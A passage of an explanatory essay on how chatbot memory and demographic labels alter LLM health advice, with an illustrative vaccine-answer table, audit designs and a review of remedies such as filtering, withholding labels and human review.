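A chatbot with memory can receive the same attributes without the user stating them in the question. Suppose a man asks for Ramadan recipes in March, gets help in May with a job application that lists his master's degree, and asks about bus routes in Rome in June. In October, he asks whether he should get a COVID-19 vaccine. Before the model receives his question, the program can add some details it saved from the earlier conversations, or text retrieved from them. The model then gets much the same information as from a prompt that begins "I am a Muslim man with a master's degree who lives in Rome".

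Sorokovikova and colleagues raise this concern about ChatGPT, which can use information from earlier conversations. People rarely mention all their attributes in one message, but a chatbot's memory feature can collect them over months. This matters because the salary gaps were largest when the researchers combined several attributes.

Audits usually exclude this route. Wang and colleagues, for example, turned off memory in their obesity study and started a new conversation for every prompt. That is the right way to isolate a label's effect, but it doesn't show what answers a long-term user would get. An auditor could test this by creating accounts whose histories differ in only one detail, such as recipes for Ramadan in one and for Lent in the other. The rest has to match because an earlier conversation's topic can affect the answer regardless of who the user is.

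### Helpful adaptation and harmful change

Not all of these effects are bad. Suppose a 70-year-old asks whether to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and the guidelines in their country recommend it. Here are three possible answers:

| | Standard answer | Helpful adaptation | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Vaccination is recommended at your age. | Yes, you should get the vaccine. | It's a personal choice. |
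| Benefit | It reduces the risk of severe disease. | It makes you less likely to get very ill. | It helps some people. |
| Common side effects | Transient fatigue and injection-site pain are common. | You may feel tired and your arm may hurt for a day or two. | Your arm may hurt. |
| Rare side effects | Serious allergic reactions are rare. | Very few people get a bad allergic reaction. Get help at once if you can't breathe well. | (missing) |

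The second and third answers would both score well on readability. The second contains everything in the first and would suit a reader with little schooling, but the third weakens the recommendation and leaves out the rare side effect.

Religion can be relevant in the same way. If a Muslim user asks about getting vaccinated during Ramadan, a good answer can add that many Muslim scholars say the injection doesn't break the fast, and that an evening appointment is another option. This addresses the user's concern without leaving out any medical advice. If the model instead tells the user to ask an imam whether to get the vaccine at all, it replaces medical advice with an assumption about the user's faith.

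The difference in HPV advice between men and women counts as harmful, whichever sex got the better answer, because the strength of the recommendation changed without a clinical reason. The climate messages in Islam's study show a milder form of the same problem, with more hedging when the reader was a woman.

Even well-meant adaptation may not achieve much. ReachMD, a medical education outlet, reports a trial with 1,297 parents whose children had not had the HPV vaccine. A GPT-4o chatbot received each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and discussed it for at least three minutes. After 45 days, only standard public health materials still had an effect on parents' intentions, which were a modest 5.88 points higher than with no message. Neither approach increased reported vaccinations. The chatbot responded to stated reasons, not demographics, so the trial doesn't rule out benefits from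 plainer language, but it weakens the case for accepting a loss of medical content to make a message more persuasive.

### What might reduce the harm

The evidence on remedies is limited. In a systematic review of 24 studies, Omar and colleagues say that debiasing algorithms and changes to prompts "showed promise", but a hospital can't tell from that phrase how much of a gap these measures would remove.

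*Robust or Suggestible?* tested a filter that removed answers in which a model cited the patient's social label as a reason. Accuracy rose for many groups, but differences between groups remained. The rise is partly a result of the design, because the prompt had already given "Yes" as the starting answer, so a model that switched to "No" was likely to cite the label. In a clinic, a filter can't simply discard an answer, because the patient still needs one.

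Leaving an irrelevant label out of the prompt is simpler, and it removes that label's direct effect. A program could withhold a patient's income when a doctor asks about a diagnosis, or a user's stored religion when the user asks about side effects. But the model may still infer the attribute from a name or an address. Some attributes, such as pregnancy, are also medically relevant.

Many researchers, including Bai and colleagues, recommend human review. A nurse who reviews plans can catch a dangerous one, but she would probably miss a difference between groups. The plans in Bai and colleagues' study scored 4.47 out of 5 on average, so most looked good individually. A nurse who reads one rural patient's plan can't tell that an urban patient's plan would have been more complete. To find that out, the hospital has to run the same case again with the other label and compare the two sets of plans.
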